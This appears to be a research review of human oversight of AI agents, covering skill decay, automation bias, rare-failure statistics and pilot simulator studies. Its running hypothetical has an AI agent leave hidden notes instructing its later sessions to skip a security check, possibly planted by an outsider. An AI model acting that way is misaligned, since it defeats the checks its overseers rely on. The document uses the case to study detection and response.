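# How people respond to rare AI failures: skill decay, training and assumed error rates

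## What a response to a rare AI failure requires

AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as maintaining software or handling customer accounts, with little human direction. As a safeguard, the organisations that run them usually name people to approve their actions, stop the agents if needed, and investigate when something goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, note that the Act requires overseers to be competent but does not specify how they should stay competent while AI does the routine work.

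Many AI failures are familiar, such as a wrong answer or broken code. A novel incident, meaning a failure unlike any the responders have met or trained for, is harder to handle. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, have examined the equivalent problem in aircraft and power stations for more than forty years. Most of the evidence comes from that work rather than from AI.

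### The steps, and who carries them out

Suppose a payments company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. One person approves or rejects the changes the agent proposes, and another monitors running jobs and can halt any of them. The agent starts leaving notes for its later sessions in configuration files, including an instruction to skip a security check that slows the work down. Nobody at the company has seen this before. Each change is small, and every automated test passes.

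Someone first has to notice the failure, perhaps from an odd comment in a changed file or an hourly check that has not run since Tuesday. Someone then has to diagnose the cause. The note could come from a fault in the agent, from an outsider who planted text for the agent to read, or from an employee who wanted the check out of the way, and each possibility calls for a different response. Next, someone must decide whether to halt the agent, which delays repairs to the payment service, or let it run, which would show more of what it is doing but risks further damage. To halt it, the company stops its sessions and withdraws its passwords, and has to remember to cancel the scheduled sessions that would read the notes overnight. To recover, the company has to find every change that went through while the check was off, undo the harmful ones and establish that the agent is fit to restart.

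People respond to a failure in three roles. An operator runs or supervises an automated system while it works and can take over or stop it. A reviewer checks the system's outputs or actions and approves, rejects or escalates them. An incident responder comes in after someone suspects a failure, to diagnose, contain and repair it. Operators and reviewers are usually the ones who notice a failure, and an operator often makes the first decision to stop or continue. Responders do most of the diagnosis and recovery, but they have not been watching the system. One person can hold two roles at once. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user typically pursues their own goal while supervising the agent.

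Other accounts divide the response similarly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. It also separates the person who corrects single outputs in real time from the developer who looks for patterns across many. This matters in the example because one stray note looks harmless but forty do not. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses detection, understanding, decision-making and action execution in its general method for analysing human error, and adds coordination between teams. The example requires coordination too, because the reviewer who spots the note still has to reach someone who can withdraw passwords.

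Cybersecurity already has people who respond to incidents for a living. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), the US government's guide to the subject, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues write that incidents were relatively rare when the previous edition appeared in 2012, and that a separate team usually dealt with each one in a day or two. Incidents now happen often, and recovery can take weeks or months. So cybersecurity responders get regular practice from their ordinary work, unlike people who wait for an AI agent to do something unheard of.

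### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why such a response is hard. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

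Operators used to stay in practice by doing the routine work that the machine now does. Bainbridge observed that experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while novices swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when he has to take over. He will also find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction.

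Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

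Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for unusual actions and more skill than the old routine required. They lack a current picture of the plant, too. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who must take over at once has to act on very little information.

Watching the machine does not make up for any of this. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could keep effective watch for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can signal a fault, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automatic system may even hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer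 can.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Operators cannot rehearse unknown faults, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems. Written procedures cannot cover every event either, and operators have to fill the gaps. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers use training, procedures and automation to reduce the variability of human behaviour, yet few of those measures would work without people who vary what they do.

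Bainbridge's paper is a five-page argument that draws on a modest number of studies, and two of its qualifications matter for AI. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutdown is simple and inexpensive. An organisation that can stop an agent this way does not need anyone to take over quickly. Gan and Gan also accept that the required reserve of human skill can be small or zero where an organisation can safely delay the decision or suspend the service. But the payments company cannot suspend its service for long, and after stopping the agent it would still have to work out which changes to undo. Bainbridge also judged that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, so a responder who has a week is better placed than an operator who has a minute.

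Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing agents erodes the abilities needed to oversee them. Their position paper relies largely on interviews and self-reports for its evidence on agents, so it supports the mechanism better than it supports any estimate of the effect's size. Many developers who now review an agent's code used to write code by hand, much like Bainbridge's former manual operators. But the analogy doesn't extend to working out why an agent leaves notes for itself, which was never a manual job, so people have no older skill to draw on for that part of the response.

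### Four reasons a response can fail

If the reviewer at the payments company approves the change that contains the note, the reason may be that she never learned to recognise such notes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who rely on agents while learning a task may never develop the foundational skills for it. In that case, she needs initial training, with exercises and feedback on the results, rather than a yearly refresher, which assumes she already learned the skill.

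Perhaps she could have recognised it two years ago but has lost the ability through lack of use, which is called skill decay. She then needs practice, and a better introductory course for new staff would not help her. The important quantity is the retention interval, which is the time between her last practice and the event that calls for the skill.

A person can also keep the skill and still lose track of the situation, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. An operator who has let the agent run since morning may not know which jobs it has finished or what it changed at noon. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that people in monitoring roles detect failures later, take in information more passively and need time to reconstruct the state of the system before they intervene. Better design can give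 operators this knowledge of the current situation, which extra training cannot. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored ways of dividing a control task between person and computer, including intermediate levels that keep the operator involved. A clear record of what the agent has done and a few minutes of handover would also help the operator catch up. Some researchers count lost skill as part of the out-of-the-loop problem, which makes it harder to see which remedy a given case needs.

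The reviewer may also defer to the machine, approving the work because the automated check showed green. Automation bias includes both missing problems that an aid fails to flag and following its wrong advice. Experts show it too, and Gan and Gan, citing an earlier review, report that training and instructions have not prevented it. A remedy therefore has to change how the work is done. One possible remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, since people agree more readily with an AI decision if they see it before making their own. Management can make deference worse. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs.

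Testing can separate most of these causes. Gan and Gan propose testing the same people with and without the automated checker, on new cases with known answers. A reviewer who finds a fault unaided but lets it through when the checker reports no fault is probably deferring to the checker. If she passed the unaided test last year but fails an equally hard one now, her skill has more likely decayed. If she has never passed, she probably never learned the skill. This kind of test will miss the out-of-the-loop problem if each case comes with a full description. Detecting that problem requires an exercise in which people take over a system that is already running.

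All four reasons concern the person, but a response can fail without any of them. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers may also not get information in time or may lack authority, and training cannot make up for problems such as a missing stop button.

### What "rare" means for one reviewer

A reviewer who checks 200 outputs in an eight-hour working day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If a certain failure occurs once in 50,000 outputs, she will encounter it on average once every 250 working days, or about once a year. If the failures occur independently, the chance that 50,000 outputs contain none is (1 − 1/50,000)^50,000, or about 37 percent. After two years, about one reviewer in seven will still not have encountered one.

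An organisation that hires more reviewers will encounter the failure more often, but its individual reviewers won't. A team of ten that checks 2,000 outputs a day encounters the failure about every 25 working days, while each member still encounters it about once a year.

She gains even less experience than that, because she learns nothing from a failure she overlooks. If she misses half, she learns from one case every two years. If the failure comes in five equally common varieties, she encounters each about once in five years. When a failure is new, she has no earlier example to draw on.

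When failures are rare, false alarms also far outnumber true ones. If about one output in 50,000 is a failure and a reviewer wrongly flags 1 percent of sound outputs, she raises about 500 false alarms for each real failure. Even if she catches every failure, only about one flag in 500 is right. A responder who has already investigated several hundred of these flags has little reason to respond quickly to the next one.

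An organisation can supply the missing experience artificially. Where real errors are too rare to test people on, Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors, called seeded errors, among verified cases. Bainbridge had warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The two positions are compatible if reviewers know that the organisation plants errors and learn afterwards which ones it planted.

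### The error rate inside every safety plan

Any safety plan that relies on a person contains an assumption about how often that person fails. If an agent produces a million outputs a year and one in 50,000 is dangerous, reviewers will receive 20 dangerous outputs. Reviewers who miss one in ten will let two through, and reviewers who miss half will let ten through. A manager who declares the agent safe because "a person checks everything" is implicitly assuming that the reviewers miss almost nothing.

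The assumption is harder to meet when a plan needs every step of the response to work. If each of the five steps, from noticing to recovery, succeeds 95 percent of the time and the steps are independent, all five succeed about 77 percent of the time. A second reviewer helps less than it seems if both reviewers rely on the same automated check, because they tend to miss the same things.

Nuclear regulators reduce guesswork by using a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person or crew fails a defined task under stated conditions. In IDHEAS-ECA, one NRC method, analysts describe a human action and its context, calculate this probability and enter it into the plant's risk model. An AI developer could make a similar estimate, but with much less evidence to support it.

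### The kinds of evidence

The reports on the AI agent incidents of 2026 come closest to the subject because they describe real people dealing with real agents, but they cover only a few events and cannot show how often other people would have succeeded. Field studies of AI at work are the next closest. Gan and Gan discuss one in which doctors, after their clinics introduced AI, found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they performed without it than they had before. The study involved real AI and real patients, but the task was routine detection, and the design could not separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients.

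Experiments on reviewers let researchers control how rare the errors are, but usually in short sessions with little at stake. Simulator studies of pilots and reactor crews cover more of the response, because researchers can surprise trained people with a failure and watch what they do from the first sign onwards. But engineers understand aircraft and reactors far better than anyone understands an AI agent, which makes these studies a weaker guide to AI failures. Accident investigations describe real emergencies in detail, but mostly those that ended badly. Error records from nuclear power and similar industries give actual probabilities, but for tasks that someone defined in advance.

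Retention studies are the least related to AI, but they measure the time since practice most exactly because the researchers know when each person last practised. They mostly test skills with a known correct performance, so they are more relevant to whether an operator can still halt an agent and withdraw its passwords than to whether anyone can work out what the agent was doing.

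## How fast unused skills fade: retention studies

Suppose the payments company trains an operator in March to stop the agent's sessions, withdraw its passwords and cancel its scheduled jobs, but she doesn't need the procedure until September. Retention studies are the best available guide to how much of the procedure she will still be able to do. In these studies, researchers teach people a task, leave them without practice for a known time, and test them again.

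Reviewers who pool the results of these studies have expressed the loss as an effect size called d. It is the average score after the gap minus the average score at the end of training, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. If trainees averaged 80 out of 100 when training ended, with a standard deviation of 10, and average 70 when they return, d is −1. If scores follow a bell curve, the average returning trainee would then score at about the 16th percentile of the group at the end of training. Because d does not depend on the original units, reviewers can combine results from typing, surgery and steering.

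### What two reviews found

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles. The average change in performance, measured in standard deviations (d), went from −0.01 immediately after training to −1.4 after more than a year without use.

The figures between those two do not follow a steady decline. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) restates them by length of gap. People tested after one to seven days had a d of about −1.0, while those tested after 29 to 90 days had only −0.65. Skill does not usually come back by itself, so the difference probably arose because researchers used different tasks at different gaps. About half of the 1998 results came from gaps of a week or less. Only 2 percent came from gaps of more than a year, so the figure of −1.4 depends on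 a handful of results.

The 1998 review also mixed physical skills with tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. Tatel repeated the analysis using only research from 1998 or earlier on skills that involve movement. In that analysis, d for accuracy was only −0.13 within the first week. At six months to a year it was −1.12, close to the −1.03 that Arthur and colleagues had found. The large early loss in the 1998 review may therefore come more from memorised material than from physical skills, but both analyses show a substantial loss after six months.

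Tatel and his supervisor, Phillip Ackerman, later published a much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Tatel's dissertation describes the same project in more detail, with 1,352 effect sizes. He and his assistants screened more than 20,000 abstracts for studies in which adults physically performed a task and took at least two objective tests, 24 hours or more apart, with little or no use of the skill in between. They left out studies where people only described a procedure aloud or answered multiple-choice questions. The tasks included golf putting, following a moving target with a control stick, and putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe.

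Earlier reviewers had sorted gaps into bands of unequal width, such as 15 to 28 days and 181 to 365 days, which made it hard to estimate a monthly loss. Tatel treated the gap as a continuous variable. He fitted a straight line to the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones, with the gap in months as the predictor. For accuracy, the line is roughly

d = −0.25 − 0.08 × months.

For speed, the line starts at −0.14 and falls by 0.06 a month. After a year without practice, the predicted d is about −1.2 for accuracy and −0.9 for speed. Tatel separately analysed scores that combine speed and accuracy, most of which came from medical and dental tasks. The line for these scores starts at −0.58 and also falls by 0.06 a month.

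These averages are a poor guide to any particular skill. The length of the gap explained only about 14 percent of the real variation between accuracy results and 5 percent between speed results, so two skills that go unused for six months may decay by very different amounts. Evidence on long gaps is also scarce. Of the 493 retention intervals in the main analysis, 44 percent were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year.

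Accuracy also declined 0.09 standard deviations a month more slowly in unpublished reports than in published ones, a difference as large as the average decline. Tatel doubts that publication bias changed his results much, partly because unpublished reports showed larger losses in accuracy overall. Even so, the average of 0.08 a month is best treated as a rough figure.

### How much of the training is left

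*Procedural skill retention and decay* estimates that people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores. Tatel calculated this by comparing the losses with the average gain during training, which was 1.49 standard deviations for accuracy, 1.89 for speed and 2.47 for mixed scores.

The monthly losses in accuracy and speed, 0.08 and 0.06, are not statistically different. Speed takes longer to halve largely because people gained more of it in training and had lost less of it by the point where the fitted line begins.

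Readers may also assume from the 6.5-month figure that skill decays exponentially, with people losing the same proportion of their remaining skill every month. The share left after t months would then be 0.5^(t/6.5), or 73 percent at three months, 53 percent at six and 28 percent at twelve. The table compares these shares with those from Tatel's straight lines.

| Months without practice | Accuracy, exponential curve | Accuracy, straight line | Speed, straight line | Mixed, straight line |
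|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 | 53% | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 9 | 38% | 36% | 62% | 54% |
| 12 | 28% | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 42% | 39% |
| 24 | 8% | none | 12% | 16% |

The data give no reason to prefer the exponential curve. Tatel found that non-linear functions fitted the speed and mixed scores no better than a line. They fitted the accuracy results better, but he rejected them as implausible because they implied that skill recovers at some point without practice.

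The straight line can't hold indefinitely either, because after about 16 months it would put people's accuracy below where it was before training. It also starts with about 17 percent of the accuracy gain already gone, which suggests that some of the loss comes early, as it would on a curve. For gaps of up to nine months, the two methods differ by only a few percentage points, so the choice hardly matters. They diverge beyond a year, where the evidence is weakest.

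The percentages are also approximate because the training gains and the later losses come from overlapping but different sets of results, each with its own standard deviation. An operator who returns after six months may well have lost about half of the accuracy she gained in training, but the estimates are too rough for a plan to depend on the difference between 52 and 53 percent.

### Why some skills fade faster

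In the 1998 review, skills faded more on cognitive tasks (average d of −1.15) than on physical tasks (−0.75). The difference between accuracy (−1.02) and speed (−0.33) was larger.

Arthur and colleagues had expected physical skills to last better than cognitive ones, partly because of how they chose their studies. People can rehearse a mental task in their heads, which should help them keep it. But the reviewers counted rehearsal as practice and excluded studies in which people did it during the gap, which removed that advantage. The kind of cognitive task probably mattered too, since nonsense syllables have no meaning or use that would help anyone remember them. In a 2013 review that Tatel summarises, Wang and colleagues looked only at training relevant to organisations. They found a smaller loss (−0.35) on mainly cognitive tasks and a slight improvement on mainly physical ones, though none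 of their gaps exceeded 180 days.

The 1998 paper suggests that accuracy fades faster than speed because it often reaches its maximum early in training. A trainee may complete the shutdown procedure without a mistake on her third attempt while still having to think about every step. Her accuracy score cannot rise further, so her trainer may conclude that she has mastered the procedure and end the training, although timing her would show that she was still learning. The paper also mentions contrary evidence from a review of space-flight skills, in which the ability to finish a task within a set time deteriorated faster than accuracy.

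Tatel tested whether other features of a task affect how fast skill at it fades. Accuracy declined 0.11 standard deviations a month more slowly on real-world tasks than on artificial laboratory tasks. Skill at complex tasks also tended to fade more slowly than skill at simple ones, perhaps because complex tasks take more effort to learn. But real-world tasks are usually more complex, so the analysis could not separate the two effects. It found no reliable difference in decay between medical, sporting, and military or transport skills.

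Researchers have long thought that people retain continuous tasks, such as steering, better than fixed sequences, such as a preflight check, because steering involves repeating the same corrections many times while a checklist involves doing each step once. The evidence is inconsistent. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite in 1998, Wang and colleagues found the expected pattern, and Tatel found it reliably only for mixed scores. A company therefore has no firm basis for assuming that its staff's skill at a shutdown sequence will fade faster or more slowly than their monitoring skills.

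Occasional use seems to help people retain skills. When people had some opportunity to perform the task during the gap, their accuracy fell 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly, a large difference compared with the average decline of 0.08. The difference in how their speed at the task declined was too small to be reliable.

The effect of extra initial training is less clear. Drawing on earlier reviews, Arthur and colleagues described overlearning (practising beyond first proficiency) as apparently the most important influence on retention. Their own analysis found little evidence for it, mainly because 87 percent of the studies did not report enough to measure it. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes an experiment in which 465 male students practised a tracking task for either one hour or eight. The longer training produced better performance, but after two years without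 practice the groups did not differ. The experiment used a simple laboratory task, and even eight hours is far less practice than an experienced operator has had.

### How testing can hide the loss

A retention test is also practice, so it can partly restore the skill that researchers are trying to measure. This was apparent in the earliest studies, when psychologists often experimented on themselves. In 1906 one of them, Swift, reported on learning to type over 50 days, stopping for just over two years and then retraining for 11 days. People in such studies at first performed worse than they had before the break, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it.

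Averaging several attempts after a gap therefore makes the loss look smaller. Suppose operators perform 90 percent of shutdown steps correctly at the end of training. Six months later, they score 60 percent on their first attempt, then 75, 85, 88 and 92 percent. The five attempts average 80 percent, which implies a loss of 10 percentage points, but the loss on the first attempt was 30 points. In an urgent incident, the operator may have no time for a second attempt. Tatel used the first attempt where he could, but many researchers had published only an average.

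An operator who has lost half of what she gained in training may not need to repeat half the course, because she will probably regain much of the lost skill in a few attempts. Time to relearn therefore measures how much retraining she needs, but it is a poor measure of how she would perform if the agent failed today.

Testing the same people more than once creates a similar bias. If researchers test a group at one month and again at six, the first test serves as extra practice, and the second comes only five months later. The group will probably do better than people left alone for the full six months. Researchers can avoid this by training two equivalent groups and testing one at each interval, but few do.

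In *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), Ackerman and Tatel gave 150 people two air traffic control tasks and two versions of a search task, then tested them again after a month. Different ways of scoring and analysing the same kind of data led to biased conclusions about decay, especially when people relearned during the test.

Even a little practice can change the result of a retention test. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, trained 81 students for five hours on a simulated oil-rig rescue. Three-person teams put out fires, closed oil valves and picked up survivors in missions of up to ten minutes. Each student had one role in team missions and performed all three in individual missions. The students returned after an average of 73 days, and some began with a team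 mission while others began with an individual one. Teams' loss of skill was smaller by about 0.7 standard deviations when members first performed the task alone. Practising as a team first did not give individuals the same benefit.

The students who first worked alone could practise every part of the job, which may explain the difference. The study had only 27 teams, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the result suggests that a company should be cautious about judging a response team by a drill its members have just rehearsed individually.

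Arthur and colleagues also point out that complex tasks take longer to test, which gives people more time to relearn them during the test. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people lost only about 0.1 standard deviations on a complex simulation after eight weeks. Longer tests, rather than better memory, may explain part of the advantage Tatel found for complex tasks.

People can also trade speed for accuracy. An operator who returns after six months might hurry through the shutdown and miss a step, so she would seem to have improved if only her time were measured and to have lost skill if only her errors were counted. Tatel found only a weak correlation (0.16) between changes in speed and changes in accuracy across studies that reported both. He also found that accuracy declined faster when the instructions had stressed speed or both speed and accuracy. He suspects that this reflects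 a change in how carefully people worked rather than a real loss of skill.

Of the 1,352 effect sizes in the dissertation, 378 showed better performance after the gap than before it. Most of these came from gaps of a week or less, where the test may have continued the training, but 122 came from longer gaps. Tatel concludes that his estimates of skill loss may be too low. An operator who must act correctly on the first attempt after a long gap could lose more than 0.08 a month.

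### From a known task to an AI incident

The operator's shutdown procedure is the part of the response most like the tasks in these studies, because its steps are known. But Tatel reviewed motor skills, and halting an agent takes little dexterity. The harder part is remembering which sessions to stop and which passwords to withdraw, which is closer to the cognitive tasks in Arthur and colleagues' 1998 review. They found less loss when people had to recognise an answer rather than recall it. A written checklist should help for the same reason, as long as it is up to date and the operator can find it.

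That last condition matters because people in a retention study normally return to the same task, but an AI agent may have a new version, new permissions and a different control screen by September. An operator who remembers March's procedure perfectly could still leave a session running, and decay rates do not measure that kind of error.

When a responder knows what to look for in the logs, such as a failed login or a skipped security check, the work resembles the search tasks that Ackerman and Tatel used. She could practise on old logs, and her employer could measure how many known faults she finds after three or six months. But when the failure is new, she must first decide which entries matter, and a test with known faults does not measure that.

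Some evidence suggests that coordination between responders also fades. In experiments by Cooke and colleagues, summarised by Arthur and colleagues, three-person crews controlling a simulated drone lost some of their ability to coordinate after ten weeks or less, though they soon recovered it. Differences in how members interacted explained more of the loss than differences in individual competence. A reviewer and the colleague who withdraws passwords could therefore both stay competent and still lose time handing over the problem.

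None of these studies tested whether people can judge intent, as a responder must when she finds the agent's notes. The 1998 review counted problem solving and decision-making as cognitive tasks, but its average of −1.15 also includes memorised lists, so it doesn't show how fast the ability to judge intent fades. The closest result is from an earlier experiment by Arthur's group, in which teams adapted to novel tasks better than individuals did.

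## How trained people handle failures they do not expect: simulator studies

People who return for a retention test know which skill the researchers will test and when, but the operator at the payments company will get no such warning. Even if she rehearsed the shutdown procedure this morning, she has to realise, while busy with something else, that the agent needs shutting down. Simulator studies can measure this difficulty separately from skill decay, because researchers can give trained people the same failure twice, once announced and once not.

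### The same emergency with and without notice

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots on three emergencies that airline crews train for: an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle; wind shear (a sudden change of wind) close to the ground; and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced these events both as they knew them from training and without warning. They took longer to respond and carried out the procedures less correctly when the event surprised them, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*.

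NASA's *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*, a slide presentation that covers the experiment, links the problem to airlines training pilots with only one example of each abnormal event. A pilot who always practises losing an engine at the same point in the take-off learns the right actions but gets little practice at recognising the failure. The pilots in the experiment may therefore never have learned this skill, rather than having lost it.

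In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues checked whether unannounced events really surprised pilots, which Casner, Geven and Williams did not report doing. They briefed 20 airline pilots, who averaged almost 7,000 flying hours, on the standard stall recovery procedure. The pilots then practised eight recoveries in a moving simulator, four of them from stalls, and repeated the last one until they did it well.

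Each pilot then faced the same new stall twice. In one version, the researchers told him that it would happen as he crossed a landmark. In the other, they led him to believe that the stall exercises were over and that he would now judge illusions of movement. Just before the landmark, they asked him to rate how sick he felt on a scale beside the throttle, which took his eyes off the instruments, and then they stalled the aircraft. Half the pilots got the surprise version first. The researchers scored four parts of the procedure from the simulator's records.

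| Part of the procedure | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.69 |
| Push the nose down before any strong roll or rudder input | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.23 |
| Answer stall warnings promptly and avoid causing another | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.61 |
| Use the trim control to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.85 |

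No pilot did better when surprised, and 14 of the 20 did worse. The largest drop was in the most important step, pushing the nose down to get the wings flying again. The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, but the sickness question probably accounts for some of the increase.

These pilots had practised the recovery earlier in the same session, so skill decay cannot explain the difference, and a plan that allows only for decay would not account for it. But the scoring was strict: a pilot who pushed the nose down while levelling the wings hard failed the second item. In both conditions, all 20 pilots recovered without a dramatic loss of height. Many also failed parts of the procedure even when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues accept that they could not train the pilots to full proficiency, and that full proficiency might protect people against surprise.

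### Surprise and startle

Landman and colleagues explain the result in terms of frames, which are sets of linked knowledge and procedures that a person uses to interpret what is happening. While events fit the frame, the right procedure comes to mind easily. When events stop fitting, the person has to notice the mismatch and switch to another frame before the right procedure comes to mind. This takes mental effort and is harder under stress. People may end up confused or settle on a new frame that is also wrong. A pilot who expects a stall has done this work beforehand. One pilot who did not expect it said afterwards that he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

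The operator at the payments company could have the same trouble. If she believes the agent is repairing the payment service, she may assume that the hourly check is missing because of the repair and that the odd note is a colleague's reminder. She may know the shutdown procedure by heart and not think of it, because she sees no reason to shut anything down.

Surprise in this sense differs from startle, which is a physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A loud alarm can startle someone who was expecting it, and a reading that drifts slowly out of range can surprise someone without startling them. Landman and colleagues measured both on a scale from 0 to 10. Average surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 between the two conditions, and average startle rose from 1.2 to 4.3. Anxiety did not differ reliably, and heart rate rose by about 14 beats a minute in both conditions. The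 experiment is therefore mainly evidence about surprise.

Being startled can itself impair pilots' performance. NLR's *Startle Effect Management*, a Dutch study for the European aviation regulator, warns that startled or surprised pilots can discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. In a simulator study, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026), pilots who startled more strongly were slower on a second task that involved listening for sounds. The Flight Safety Foundation cites a researcher who said that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds.

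Being startled for half a minute can decide the outcome when an aircraft is near the ground. It matters much less to a responder who is reading an agent's logs, and few AI failures begin with anything startling. Surprise is the greater concern there, because a wrong frame lasts until the person gives it up, however long that takes.

Experience with odd failures may help people handle ones they do not expect. Werfelman (2023), in *Managing the Unexpected*, describes a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed readings. Test pilots deal with unusual aircraft behaviour as part of their work, but employers also select them for the job, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from practice.

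### Manual flying after years of automation

The pilots in the stall experiments had fresh skills but misleading expectations. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) instead studied pilots who had spent years supervising automation. They put 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and removed the automatic systems in stages. An assistant in the other seat carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

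The pilots still steered fairly well by hand. Only two of the 16 said that they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off (the flight director displays which control movements to make). Yet when the group flew an arrival that way, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 occasions and from the assigned altitude five times. With the autopilot on, they never strayed from the course and strayed from the altitude once. They controlled speed less well, especially in the rush of an abandoned landing.

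The pilots' navigation was much worse. Modern flight computers follow the route and move on to each new leg automatically, and none of the pilots ever practised without one. Nearly all could still tune the old radio equipment and fly to a radio beacon, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what should happen next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

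The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them.

| Fault | Remarked that something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Worked out the cause | Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging behind | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Heading indicator off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% |
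| False airspeed on all displays | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Only one pilot failed to comment on one of the faults. But three-quarters of the pilots followed the faulty altimeter away from their assigned height, including all five who never looked at another altimeter. With the false airspeed, 15 of 16 set off the stall warning at least once, even though 15 of 16 also worked out the cause. Half of them resolved the problem within two warnings, while the rest had between four and 13. Similarly, a reviewer at the payments company might say "that's odd" about the agent's note and still approve the change, so an exercise that only records whether she noticed would miss the failure.

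Seven of the pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the other nine on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may have covered only a few familiar failures. With only 16 pilots, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The results for attention were clearer. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time on autopilot and 7 percent when they flew with neither autopilot nor flight director. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76).

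Casner and colleagues read this as a sign that pilots who stop following the automation lose the thinking skills it replaces. The finding fits a 1971 experiment they describe, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. Their control skills lasted, but their memory for procedures and similar thinking skills had deteriorated significantly. However, the 2014 study did not test the same pilots at an earlier date, so it cannot show that the weaker ones had once been better. Some people may simply concentrate less and navigate less well. With a sample of 16, the measured correlation of 0.56 is also compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8.

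### How long drivers take to take over

Research on partly automated cars offers far more data than research on pilots, but most drivers have no special training in taking over from the automation. In a typical experiment, the simulated car drives itself until it reaches a situation it cannot handle, then signals the driver to take control. Researchers often measure takeover time, which runs from that signal to the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down.

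*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) report in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that the 520 average take-over times in that analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Each of the 520 is the average for a group of drivers in one set of conditions. Individual drivers could have been much slower than any of these averages, as Martens and Zhang (2020) warned in a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*.

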